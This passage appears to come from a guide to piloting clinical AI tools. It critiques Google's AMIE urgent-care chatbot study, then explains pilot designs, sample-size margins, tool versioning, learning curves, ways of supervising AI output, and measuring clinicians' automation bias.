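One clinician rated AMIE's effect on the visit "somewhat harmful". Hits Radio reports that the chatbot had listed cancer as a possibility, which made the patient anxious. Emotional distress was one of the stopping criteria, but a patient can look calm on a call and worry for the next four days. The team learned of the harm only because it also surveyed the clinicians, and clinicians did not return more than a third of those surveys.

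### How good were the diagnoses?

AMIE's first seven suggestions included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases (90%). The diagnosis was among the top three in 73 cases (75%) and first in 55 (56%). All three figures count a suggestion that was "very close" to the final diagnosis as a match.

Two of the three internists who had settled the final diagnoses also did this scoring, now with AMIE's list in front of them. They scored separately and discussed their disagreements. One of the two, Adam Rodman, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded. Scorers from outside the team would have made the result more convincing.

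The final diagnoses were also not fully independent of the AI. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, and it rested on a clinician's judgement. Many of those clinicians had been sent AMIE's list before the visit, and if it influenced them, their diagnoses would have been more likely to match it, raising AMIE's score. AMIE did score somewhat higher in these cases than in the 46 confirmed by a test, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and the untested cases may have been easier.

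The team also compared AMIE's lists of diagnoses and its plans with those of the clinicians. Eight internists rated them, three for each patient, without being told which came from the AI. To disguise the source, the team cut both lists to the same length, since AMIE's were usually longer, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite the plans in a common format. The ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. The internists rated the clinicians' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004).

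The disguise only partly worked. Brodeur and colleagues report that the raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases. When they guessed, they were right about 70% of the time (59 ÷ 84), so any bias for or against AI could have affected the scores.

The comparison was also uneven, because the clinicians could examine the patient, read the medical record and consult AMIE's transcript, whereas AMIE had only the chat. Google's own account, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), attributes AMIE's less practical plans to this handicap. That's plausible, since an AI that cannot press on a sore abdomen may reasonably ask for a scan, but the study did not give AMIE the records to test the explanation. The lack of a significant difference with 98 patients also does not show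 that AMIE and the clinicians were equally good.

In an exploratory analysis of how AMIE's list changed during each chat, AMIE's stated confidence rose as it gathered more information, whether or not its final list was right, and did not predict its accuracy. If this holds in larger studies, clinicians could not use the AI's stated confidence to decide which of its suggestions to check.

### "Helpful in 75%" of what?

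Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of those surveys, they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. In 33 of the remaining 44, or 75%, the clinician called AMIE "very" or "somewhat" helpful for preparing. This 75% is the most quoted result on usefulness.

| Clinician's answer | Share reported | Surveys | Share of all 98 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful for preparing | 75% | 33 of 44 | 34% |
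| Harmless or somewhat harmless | 68% | 30 of 44 | 31% |
| Trusted the information | 64% | 28 of 44 | 29% |
| Probably or definitely changed what they did | 57% | 25 of 44 | 26% |

The 75% covers only clinicians who read the material and returned the survey. All 98 visits give a better basis for judging the effect on the clinic as a whole. Clinicians confirmed that AMIE helped in 34% of them. If every missing survey had been favourable, the figure would be 71 of 98, or 72%, so the true share lies between 34% and 72%. Clinicians who ignored the transcript were probably less likely to return the survey, which suggests a figure towards the lower end.

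The 44 surveys are also a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for 33 of 44 runs from about 61% to 85%. A change in what clinicians did isn't necessarily an improvement, since a clinician might have ordered a useful test or an unnecessary one.

In interviews, clinicians compared the transcripts to the work of a third-year medical student. They said patients arrived with a clearer story, which let the clinicians spend the visit checking the facts and discussing what to do. But the team interviewed the ten clinicians who had seen the most study patients, and their views may not represent those of the other 67 who had agreed to take part.

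Patients returned about 90% of their surveys. Their attitudes to AI became more favourable after the chat and stayed that way after the appointment. But they filled in the second questionnaire after a physician had answered their questions in the debrief, so some of the improvement may be due to the physician. They also knew that someone was watching, which often changes how people behave and answer. Fewer than half felt that AMIE was honest or would keep their information confidential, a worse result than in the studies with actors.

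### What went wrong in running it

Recruitment was slower than expected. The team first offered $25 for the chat and another $25 for an optional interview, and raised the payments to $50 midway. Even so, they completed only about three chats a week. At that pace, this clinic would need about 40 years to recruit the 6,400 patients in the earlier example of a trial on hospital readmissions. Many patients who had agreed to interviews dropped out, so the team began interviewing people straight after the chat instead. This kept more of them, but they could not yet describe the appointment.

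Patients needed a computer because, as a safeguard, the supervisor had to see their shared screen. This excluded people who had only a phone, and supervisors still had to help many patients with logins, microphones and screen sharing. These technical demands probably helped skew the sample towards younger people. More than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60, while only 39% of the participants gave their age as 50 or older. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed longer chats, because they typed slowly and had more medicines and illnesses to describe. Older patients may gain the most from a thorough history before the visit, but the pilot has the least evidence about them.

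After 50 chats, AMIE became too slow because the research system lacked computing power. The team switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster model, and expected little loss of quality. This fixed the delays, but the results combine two versions of the AI, with about 50 patients each. Even if one version was noticeably worse at diagnosis, the difference could easily go undetected in samples that small.

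The weakest step was getting the transcript to the clinician. AMIE ran as a separate web application with no connection to the clinic's records, so staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it. Under the study's public registration, reproduced in Tundra Space's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*, clinicians were to review the summary before the visit, but according to more than a quarter of the returned surveys, this had not happened. Some clinicians also disliked receiving the material outside their usual preparation time, because they had to review the same patient twice. When a resident saw the patient, only the resident received the transcript, although an attending physician had to approve the plan.

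### What Google did next

On 3 February 2026, five weeks before the Boston results came out, Google announced a randomised trial with Included Health, a company that provides medical care by phone and video across the United States. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, said the trial would recruit consenting patients nationwide and compare the AI with standard practice, once an ethics board approved it. They cited "strong indications of safety" from Boston and said the results would follow. Google already had the data, but for those five weeks outsiders could not check whether they justified a randomised trial.

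The study had launched by 17 June, according to Schaekermann's *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health* (2026). In July, the American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026) described it as the next step in a gradual programme, after the tests with actors and the Boston study. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026. Google's announcement didn't give a registration number, sample size, main outcome or method of supervision, so outsiders can't yet tell how much the Boston study shaped the design.

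Peer-reviewed publication came later still, in the *Lancet*. Google announced it on 8 October in a post by Schaekermann (2026), *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. That title is stronger than a single-arm study can support, because nobody measured those relationships in similar patients who did not use the chatbot. Google had been more careful in March, when Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam wrote that the study could not support numerical claims about benefit over ordinary care. Hits Radio quotes the authors as saying that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". In the same report, Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, points out that the study cannot show how safe the approach would be without such close supervision.

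The new trial will probably need a different way to supervise chats, since assigning a physician to each one would be hard to sustain nationwide. It would then test a safeguard that the Boston team did not try. The comparison with clinicians may also be closer, because a doctor on a video call can't do a full physical examination either. Licensing will matter too, as it did for the Boston patient who was in the wrong state.

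The trial may also use a different AI. Schaekermann and Chen describe a system that draws on AMIE and two other Google projects, one that interprets data from wearable devices and one that helps people find health information. If the trial's system differs much from the one used in Boston, the trial team would have good reason to start with a small group and a planned pause of their own.

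## How are the design, the comparison and the number of participants chosen?

A team usually chooses a pilot design to settle whatever it is least sure of. If it doesn't know whether patients will finish a chat with an AI, as in Boston, it can give the chatbot to everyone. To find out whether doctors will accept having the tool randomly assigned, a team has to try random assignment. Five designs cover most pilots. Several of the clearest recent examples come from tools that draft notes, because hospitals have adopted those fastest, but the designs work the same way for tools that advise on treatment.

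After discussion, the experts who developed DECIDE-AI made a comparison group optional for early studies. Most studies in their literature search had one, usually the same clinicians working without the AI. According to Vasey and colleagues, a comparison can give an early indication of the size of effect that a later trial should look for. But an early study rarely has enough people to measure that effect reliably, and existing records often show how patients fare under usual care.

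### Single-arm studies

Researchers use a single-arm study to find out whether people can and will use a tool, and what goes wrong when they do. Stanford (2026) describes a ten-week pilot of MedAgentBrief, software that drafts hospital discharge summaries. From 1 August 2025, the 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received a secure email every morning with a draft for each of their patients.

This design is cheap and quick, and giving the tool to a whole unit avoids relying on volunteers, but it leaves researchers without a comparison group. One Stanford physician, Liang, estimates that a summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes to write, depending on how complex the case is. If she spent 10 minutes correcting each of the tool's drafts, she could save between 5 and 20 minutes per summary, and the team could not tell where in that range the average fell. Doctors would also be comparing the tool with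 their memory of how they worked before.

### Before-and-after studies

In a before-and-after study, the team takes the same measurement before and after switching the tool on, but any difference may have other causes. A clinic that measures visit length in January and again in May is also comparing flu season with spring. Managers often buy a tool after an unusually bad period, and the next few months would probably have been better even without it.

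The people who answer a survey may also change between rounds. The systematic review *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* lists Albrecht's 2025 American study of Abridge, an app that records a consultation and drafts the note. The researchers received survey answers from 93 of 181 clinicians before the app arrived and from 99 of 133 afterwards. If some of the 48 people missing from the second count had given up on the app, the later answers would make the clinicians' experience look better than it was. Following the same named people through both surveys removes most of this problem.

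When the University of Wisconsin's health system piloted an AI scribe (software that listens to a visit and writes the note), the share of diagnosis codes that the notes supported fell from 79% to 35%. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) attributes the fall to a change the hospital had also made to its note template. The AI would have appeared to be the cause in a simple before-and-after comparison. Accuracy returned to its old level after staff redesigned the template and trained the users.

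### Crossover studies

In a crossover study, each clinician works both with and without the tool. Researchers compare each clinician's work under the two conditions, so differences between clinicians, such as how fast they work, don't obscure the tool's effect. This makes the design attractive when only a few clinicians are available.

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare, which estimates a patient's risk from their records and shows which measurements drive the estimate. Sixteen kidney specialists and obstetricians did assigned tasks with and without the tool, and the researchers varied which condition came first. With the tool, clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence in their diagnoses, but they were about as accurate as without it. Sixteen people are too few to rule out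 a real gain in accuracy. A larger study should still watch for confidence rising without a rise in accuracy.

The main threat is carry-over, where the first condition affects the second. Drug researchers leave a gap, called a washout, until the first drug has left the body, but clinicians can't be made to forget what they learned from an AI tool. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, pharmacists reviewed one set of cases with AI help and another without it, at least a day apart and in random order. The gap may help with tiredness but probably does little about learning. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians alternated between conditions over eight cases, and the researchers used eight different case orders.

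Both studies used cases that affected nobody's care, and crossovers are easiest in that setting. In a clinic, researchers can't control when patients arrive. In the 2026 protocol *Feasibility and Acceptability of a Novel Algorithm for Physicians*, 24 physicians use an algorithm for prescribing exercise (not described as AI) with one patient and a different method with another, in random order. Because the appointments already exist, there is no washout, and the team will adjust for carry-over in the analysis. That adjustment will be based on little data, because each physician sees only one patient in each condition.

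### Staggered rollout

A hospital that has already decided to give everyone the tool can still learn something by choosing at random who gets it first. Trial methodologists call this a stepped-wedge design. After its pilot phase, Wisconsin used one to test the AI scribe on 66 clinicians over 24 weeks, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials, a US site on trial methods. The researchers allotted the clinicians to three groups that started six weeks apart:

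| Weeks | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | No scribe | No scribe | No scribe |
| 7–12 | Scribe | No scribe | No scribe |
| 13–18 | Scribe | Scribe | No scribe |
| 19–24 | Scribe | Scribe | Scribe |

The trade site Consultant360 reports that clinicians spent 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) less per day on documentation and felt less exhausted by work. This was a full trial, with enough clinicians for a 90% chance of detecting a worthwhile change in well-being. A pilot could use the same design with fewer people to rehearse training clinicians and switching on the tool.

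The design's weakness, as the table shows, is that some clinicians work with the scribe while others work without it only in weeks 7 to 18. The rest of the evidence compares earlier weeks with later ones, so the analysis has to separate the scribe's effect from the season's. The groups also get different amounts of practice. By the end, group 1 has used the scribe for 18 weeks and group 3 for six. Group 3 has also had months to hear from colleagues what the tool is like.

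### Small randomised pilots

In a small randomised pilot, the team rehearses the later trial, including the randomisation. They can find out whether clinicians accept their assigned group, whether the two groups stay separate and whether the measurements work, but almost never whether the tool is better.

Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomised 21 eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025. Four withdrew for lack of time before learning their group, leaving 17. Each doctor wrote a discharge summary and then a referral letter for six invented patients. Eight edited drafts that an AI had extracted from the records, and nine started from a template. Because the patients were invented, the pilot tested the task and the measurements but not how well the tool would fit into a working ward.

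Doctors with AI drafts finished each summary about 59 seconds faster, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower. They took about 53 seconds longer on each referral, with an interval from 7 seconds faster to 113 seconds slower. The pilot therefore doesn't establish whether AI drafts save or add time for either document. The results for referral quality were clearer. On a ten-point scale, specialists who did not know the source gave edited AI drafts 8.0 on average, compared with 6.8 for the doctors' own referrals and 5.3 for unedited AI drafts.

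Every doctor in the pilot wrote the summary before the referral, so those working without AI had already read the record closely when they started the referral. That may be part of the reason the AI saved no time on the referral. Takayama and colleagues recommend varying the task order in future studies.

Randomising only 17 people can also leave the groups unbalanced. In the group with AI drafts, five of the eight doctors already used generative AI at least three days a week, compared with three of the nine in the other group. Any advantage of the drafts may therefore partly reflect these doctors' greater experience with AI.

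When the pilot runs in real clinics, the team also has to decide whether to randomise patients, doctors or whole clinics. If it randomises patients, the same doctor will treat some with the tool and some without it, and may use what the tool taught them on both groups. If it randomises doctors, those with the tool may still pass on what they learn when they talk to colleagues without it. Penda Health gave its tool, AI Consult, to a random half of the clinicians in each of its clinics, and one clinician noticed "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Randomising whole clinics would reduce this leakage but leave far fewer units to compare.

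### Two sets of participants

Because DECIDE-AI counts clinicians as participants, a team has to justify the number of clinicians as well as the number of patients, and explain how it recruited both. Many pilots plan the number of patients and take whichever clinicians come forward. In *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025), a three-month randomised pilot of another AI scribe, all 45 clinicians were volunteers, 25 with the scribe and 20 without. Randomising volunteers makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but it does not show how the tool would perform with colleagues who did not want it.

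Clinicians' experience affects how they use the software. In the AICare study, senior clinicians examined the underlying data to challenge the AI's reasoning, and took slightly longer over their tasks. Junior clinicians explored less and used the tool to organise their own analysis. A pilot with only senior staff could therefore miss the users most likely to follow bad advice, and one with only juniors could underestimate the time the tool takes.

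A practical method is to draw up a small grid before recruiting, with seniority (junior or senior) against attitude to AI (keen, neutral or sceptical), and to keep inviting people until every cell has someone in it. A short questionnaire can measure attitudes. Sites can be varied in the same way. Zhu and colleagues chose two specialties and two tiers of hospital, and a pilot that will lead to a national trial needs at least one site with slow computers and few staff. With only two or three sites, it is better to choose them for their differences than at random, since a random choice may well produce similar ones.

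Patients also vary in their experience with chatbots. In the Boston pilot, 38% of participants used chatbots less than once a month or never, and 37% used them several times a week. The pilot therefore covered both ends of experience, though it covered the range of ages less well.

### How many people?

For a full trial, researchers work out how many people they need to detect an effect. For a pilot that measures feasibility, they ask instead how precisely they need to know a figure such as the completion rate. The usual approximation for the margin of error on a percentage is:

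margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the proportion, n is the number of people, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. In Boston, 100 of the 114 people who began a chat finished it, so p is 0.877. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.877 × 0.123 ÷ 114), or about 0.06. The completion rate is therefore 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 94%.

If 22 of 29 clinicians, about 75%, agree that a tool is useful, the same formula gives a margin of about 16 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 60% to 91%. Whether this is precise enough depends on the decision. A team that would go ahead at 85% and redesign the tool at 65% would learn very little from these answers, because both figures fall within that range.

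The same formula can be used to calculate how many people a pilot needs for a chosen margin of error. Estimating a figure of around 75% to within 10 points takes about 72 people, and to within 5 points about 288, because halving the margin takes four times as many people. The Boston team did not set its target of 100 chats this way, so its 6-point margin was a result of the plan.

*An AI-based chatbot to support health-related social needs*, the protocol for a chatbot that helps families with needs such as housing or food, properly justifies its sample size in advance. The researchers will enrol 100 caregivers and hope to keep at least 70% of them for six months. If exactly 70% stay, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, so the pilot could not rule out a true retention rate near 60%.

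Many pilots follow a rule of thumb of 12 people per group. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* explains that the rule is based on estimating how much an outcome varies, which helps in planning the next trial. It was not meant for estimating percentages. If 9 of 12 people complete a study, the true completion rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 91%. The guide recommends basing the number on the pilot's stated purpose, and suggests 30 to 50 people for a pilot that checks whether a questionnaire is reliable.

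These calculations all assume that each answer is independent, but answers from visits to the same doctor are not, because a doctor who ignores the tool on Monday will probably ignore it on Tuesday. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that allows for this when participants are grouped. It multiplies p × (1 − p) ÷ n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people per group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than people in different groups) to 1 (identical). It also replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier when there are few groups.

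Across the trials that Hemming and colleagues collected, the median ρ for feasibility measures was 0.07. Treating each clinician as a group, and assuming that clinicians open the tool's advice in half of all visits, the formula gives these margins:

| Clinicians | Visits each | Total visits | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering ignored | – | 200 | ±7 points |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | ±22 points |
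| 10 | 20 | 200 | ±12 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | ±9 points |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | ±11 points |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | ±8 points |

Spreading the original 200 visits over twenty clinicians narrows the margin of error more than doubling the visits of ten clinicians, which barely changes it. The true margins may be wider, because measures that depend on staff behaviour tend to have a higher ρ. In one large set of maternity-care measures, a quarter of the values were above 0.33. With a ρ of 0.33, ten clinicians with 20 visits each give a margin of about 22 points.

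In the Japanese pilot, the 102 summaries came from 17 doctors, and Takayama and colleagues rightly allowed for this in their main analysis. When they repeated the analysis as if each summary came from a different doctor, the estimate stayed at 59 seconds saved, but the confidence interval narrowed just enough to make the result statistically significant (p = 0.047).

### Freezing the tool or improving it

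Suppose doctors complain in week two that half the alerts are useless, and the developers can fix this in an afternoon. The team then has to choose between mixing results from two versions of the tool and spending the remaining weeks measuring a version that nobody intends to keep.

The DECIDE-AI experts had mixed opinions on changing a tool during a study. Changes during a comparative trial are questionable unless the protocol provides for them, and some researchers think they make the results impossible to interpret. But an early study usually has a different purpose, and Vasey and colleagues conclude that rounds of redesign, done safely and reported openly, can fit the tool to its users and improve the chance that a stable version succeeds later. Under the guideline, researchers may therefore make changes, but should report when and why they made each one and any shift in results afterwards.

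Changing the tool during a pilot makes the results for each version less precise. The Boston team changed its model halfway through to fix delays. If its 114 patients had instead been split evenly over three versions, the margin of error on each version's completion rate would have been about 10 percentage points instead of 6. Three things make this loss of precision manageable.

The team sets dates for revising the tool in advance, say every three weeks, and collects complaints in between. Before each release, it runs the new version on logged cases to check that the changes have not broken anything else. If there is a safety fault, the team repairs the tool or switches it off at once.

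The team logs a version number with every piece of advice, covering the model, its instructions, the alert thresholds and the screen design, so that it can tell whether a change in results followed a change in the software. Wisconsin's researchers also watched for unannounced drift by comparing how time spent on notes, work outside working hours and use of the scribe changed in two groups over the same period.

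The team uses an unchanged version of the tool for the last weeks of the pilot. It calculates the size of this final phase from how precise its estimates need to be, and it reports the earlier weeks separately.

Penda's rollout came close to this pattern. In February 2025, during an induction month, the company adjusted AI Consult's alert thresholds and instructions after complaints from clinicians. For example, it stopped the tool from asking for tests that the clinics did not offer. About 13% of clinicians' ratings of the tool's advice were negative in the first two weeks, and between 4% and 7% were negative in each week after that. The main analysis covered only the visits from 1 March to 18 April.

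Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that conventional randomised trials are too slow and static for software that keeps changing. They propose continuous monitoring, with rules agreed beforehand for when a warning sign should trigger a new study. Their case is strongest for trials that last years, because the tool may be obsolete by the time the results appear. Freezing the tool for six weeks at the end of a pilot carries much less of that risk, and without a freeze the team can't say which version it is recommending for the trial.

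### Learning curves

Results change even when the tool stays the same, because clinicians are still learning to use it. A learning curve plots a clinician's performance against their experience with the tool, which is usually best measured by the number of cases they have handled with it. Plotting performance by date instead would mix the effect of learning with the effects of the season and any new software version.

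Penda's data show a learning effect measured against a comparison group. AI Consult reads a clinician's entries during the visit and marks them green, yellow or red. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that the share of visits in which the first mark was red fell from 45% to 35% over eleven weeks among clinicians who could see the marks, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who couldn't. The first mark reflects what the clinician wrote before getting any advice in that visit, so the fall suggests that clinicians had started to avoid mistakes on their own. Some of it may only be that they learned to write entries the software was less likely to mark red.

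The tool's measured benefit also grew. Clinicians with AI Consult made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than the others in the induction month (confidence interval −3.0% to 11.1%) and 12.7% fewer in the main period (6.8% to 18.3%). These intervals overlap, and for errors in ordering tests the benefit was slightly smaller in the main period than in the first month. The growth may reflect learning by clinicians, Penda's improvements to the software, or the coaching and rankings against colleagues that Penda introduced in March, and the study cannot separate these effects.

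Averages also hide differences in how clinicians learn. The most responsive tenth of clinicians at first left an unresolved red mark on up to 20% of their visits, and later left none. The least responsive got worse again towards the end, and the researchers suspect these clinicians had stopped engaging with the tool. A pilot of volunteers would probably have missed them.

If a pilot finds a learning curve, the trial can give each clinician a practice period and count only the visits after their results level off. But measuring the curve needs many cases from each clinician, and a precise result also needs many clinicians. At Penda, clinicians with the tool had a median of 395 visits each, enough to follow how individuals' results changed. In Boston, 77 clinicians agreed to take part, but only 100 patients completed a chat. The 61 residents in that group had only 26 of those patients, so most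 residents could not have become practised at reading the AI's transcripts.

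## How are patients protected while the tool is in use?

During a pilot, clinicians are still learning to use the tool and developers may still be correcting it, so clinicians will miss some of its mistakes. Before the pilot starts, the team has to decide who will check the output, and whether they will do so before or after it can affect a patient.

### From live supervision to spot checks

In the strictest arrangement, a physician watches the AI live and can stop it or correct a dangerous statement within moments, as in the Boston pilot of AMIE. Brodeur and colleagues describe this as resource intensive, and the supervisors told them that they mostly observed because the chats needed little intervention. Live supervision can also hide the tool's weaknesses, because patients who know a doctor is watching are less likely to challenge the chatbot with claims they found online. Such claims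 can lead a language model to give bad advice.

Approving each output before it takes effect requires less of a clinician's time. Utah is testing this with an AI from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions. It covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The patient answers a chatbot's questions, and the software looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In the first phase, a doctor reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it, though the state plans to let the AI act alone later.

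Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors working for Doctronic agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They therefore disagreed with a renewal in about 6.5% of all cases. The state has since begun an independent review.

A reviewer also needs enough information to spot a mistake. A doctor who cannot see the patient's full record won't know about a kidney problem the patient forgot to mention. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records.

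Reviewers can miss errors even when they have the right information. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients' messages missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty drafts. Checking seems to work better for clinical notes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

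Careful checking also uses up the time the drafts were meant to save. In the simulations that *For the record* covers, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, which would add up to 90 minutes for 20 patients. CTBH, a research centre at Dartmouth College, reports an analysis of more than 146,000 message conversations that found AI drafts did not consistently reduce clinicians' workload and sometimes added editing.

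Most AI decision-support tools protect patients by leaving the decision to a clinician, who can accept, change or ignore the AI's advice. This needs no extra staff, and the clinician can examine the patient before deciding, but no second person checks the decision.

A team can also let the output reach the patient and review it afterwards. Alan, a French health insurer, did this with Mo, a chatbot that answers members' medical questions. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports that a GP had to rate each message within 15 minutes and could hide it or stop Mo at any point. After every chat, the GP had to contact the patient to confirm or add to the advice. Over three weeks, the GPs rated 45 of 1,265 messages (3.6%) as poor and hid three, none of which led to harm. They found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one of the 298 completed conversations, but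 rated none as dangerous overall. The GPs worked for Alan's own service, so an outside panel might have judged Mo more harshly.

The GP had up to fifteen minutes to look at a message. Mo usually answered within seconds and patients in about a minute, so a conversation of four or five messages could end before the GP had to look at the first one. The GP's message at the end partly makes up for this, provided the patient hasn't already acted on the advice.

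Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth, had similar oversight. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) compared it with a waiting list in 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Participants with the chatbot sent an average of 260 messages each. If half of the 210 had it, they sent about 27,000 messages, or nearly a thousand per staff intervention. According to MedPath, one researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, monitored all the messages. One person can't do that around the clock, and Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) notes that use rose at times such as the middle of the night.

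The lightest option is to review a sample. Healthesystems reports that after Utah's first 250 patients, doctors will review the AI's decisions for the next 1,000 only after they are made. According to Fortune (2026), which describes the first phase as 250 renewals for each category of drug, doctors will later check 10%. If the rate of disputed renewals stays at one in 15, there will be about 65 in every 1,000 requests. Reviewing every request would find all 65, though some patients would already have collected the drug. A 10% sample would find six or seven. The state can use sampling to detect a rising error rate, but it does little for patients outside the sample.

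Software can help by flagging the cases that most need a person's attention. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of pilot participants triggered an automatic safety alert. A clinician reviewed each alert, and none was serious enough for a phone call. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, another chatbot pilot, there were no alerts. These pilots showed that the workload was manageable with fairly low-risk participants, but not whether the filters would catch a real emergency. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* found that most of the studies it reviewed reported no human monitoring.

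How closely clinicians need to supervise the tool depends mainly on how quickly a mistake could cause harm and whether anyone could undo it. Clinicians can review a poor answer about diet that evening, but they need to catch a wrong insulin dose before the patient takes it.

### Why a person in the loop is no guarantee

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's advice without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which the clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the clinician misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the screen design and who is accountable, so a pilot team can't assume that a figure measured for another tool applies to its own.

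*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

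The average includes three cases with no planted errors. If the doctors did equally well on those, they lost about 28 points on the other three. The training didn't fully protect them from the errors. It may have helped, but there was no untrained group to compare them with. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

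In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. An answer was correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of the AI-aided estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the errors larger. Some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, because people can change their answers over two weeks without any AI, and no group repeated the task unaided.

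*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment that gives some idea of how much experience helps. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
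|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the tool's suggestion was wrong. This figure probably exaggerates the risk in a clinic, where a patient's history and earlier scans would give the radiologist other reasons to doubt the suggestion.

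Evidence from live care is much thinner. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that prepared patients for appointments with specialists. The researchers tested whether a classifier could tell the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from the notes of those who didn't. The classifier did little better than chance, which they treat as compelling evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the AI's content. This result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but the test couldn't have detected a doctor who accepted one dangerous suggestion in every 50 visits, because that would barely change the overall pattern of the notes.

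### Measuring automation bias in a pilot

The most direct method is to ask clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the advice, and their final decision afterwards. Suppose a pilot does this for 300 visits. In 20 of them the doctor was right at first and the tool was wrong, and the doctor switched to the wrong answer in 6. In another 40 the doctor was wrong at first and the tool was right, and the doctor switched to the right answer in 24. The tool's advice therefore corrected 24 diagnoses and made 6 wrong, a net gain of 18.

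The 6 correct diagnoses that doctors changed to wrong ones are 2% of all visits, but 30% of the visits in which the doctor was right and the tool was wrong. The 7% that Rosbach and colleagues report is a share of all cases, so it depends heavily on how often the tool errs. A figure like the 30% is better for predicting what would happen if the tool became less accurate. A pilot should report both figures. It should also report how many wrong diagnoses doctors corrected after using the tool, because a team that counted only the harm might abandon a useful tool.

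For advice in the form of a number, such as a patient's risk of a heart attack, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (tool's estimate − first estimate)

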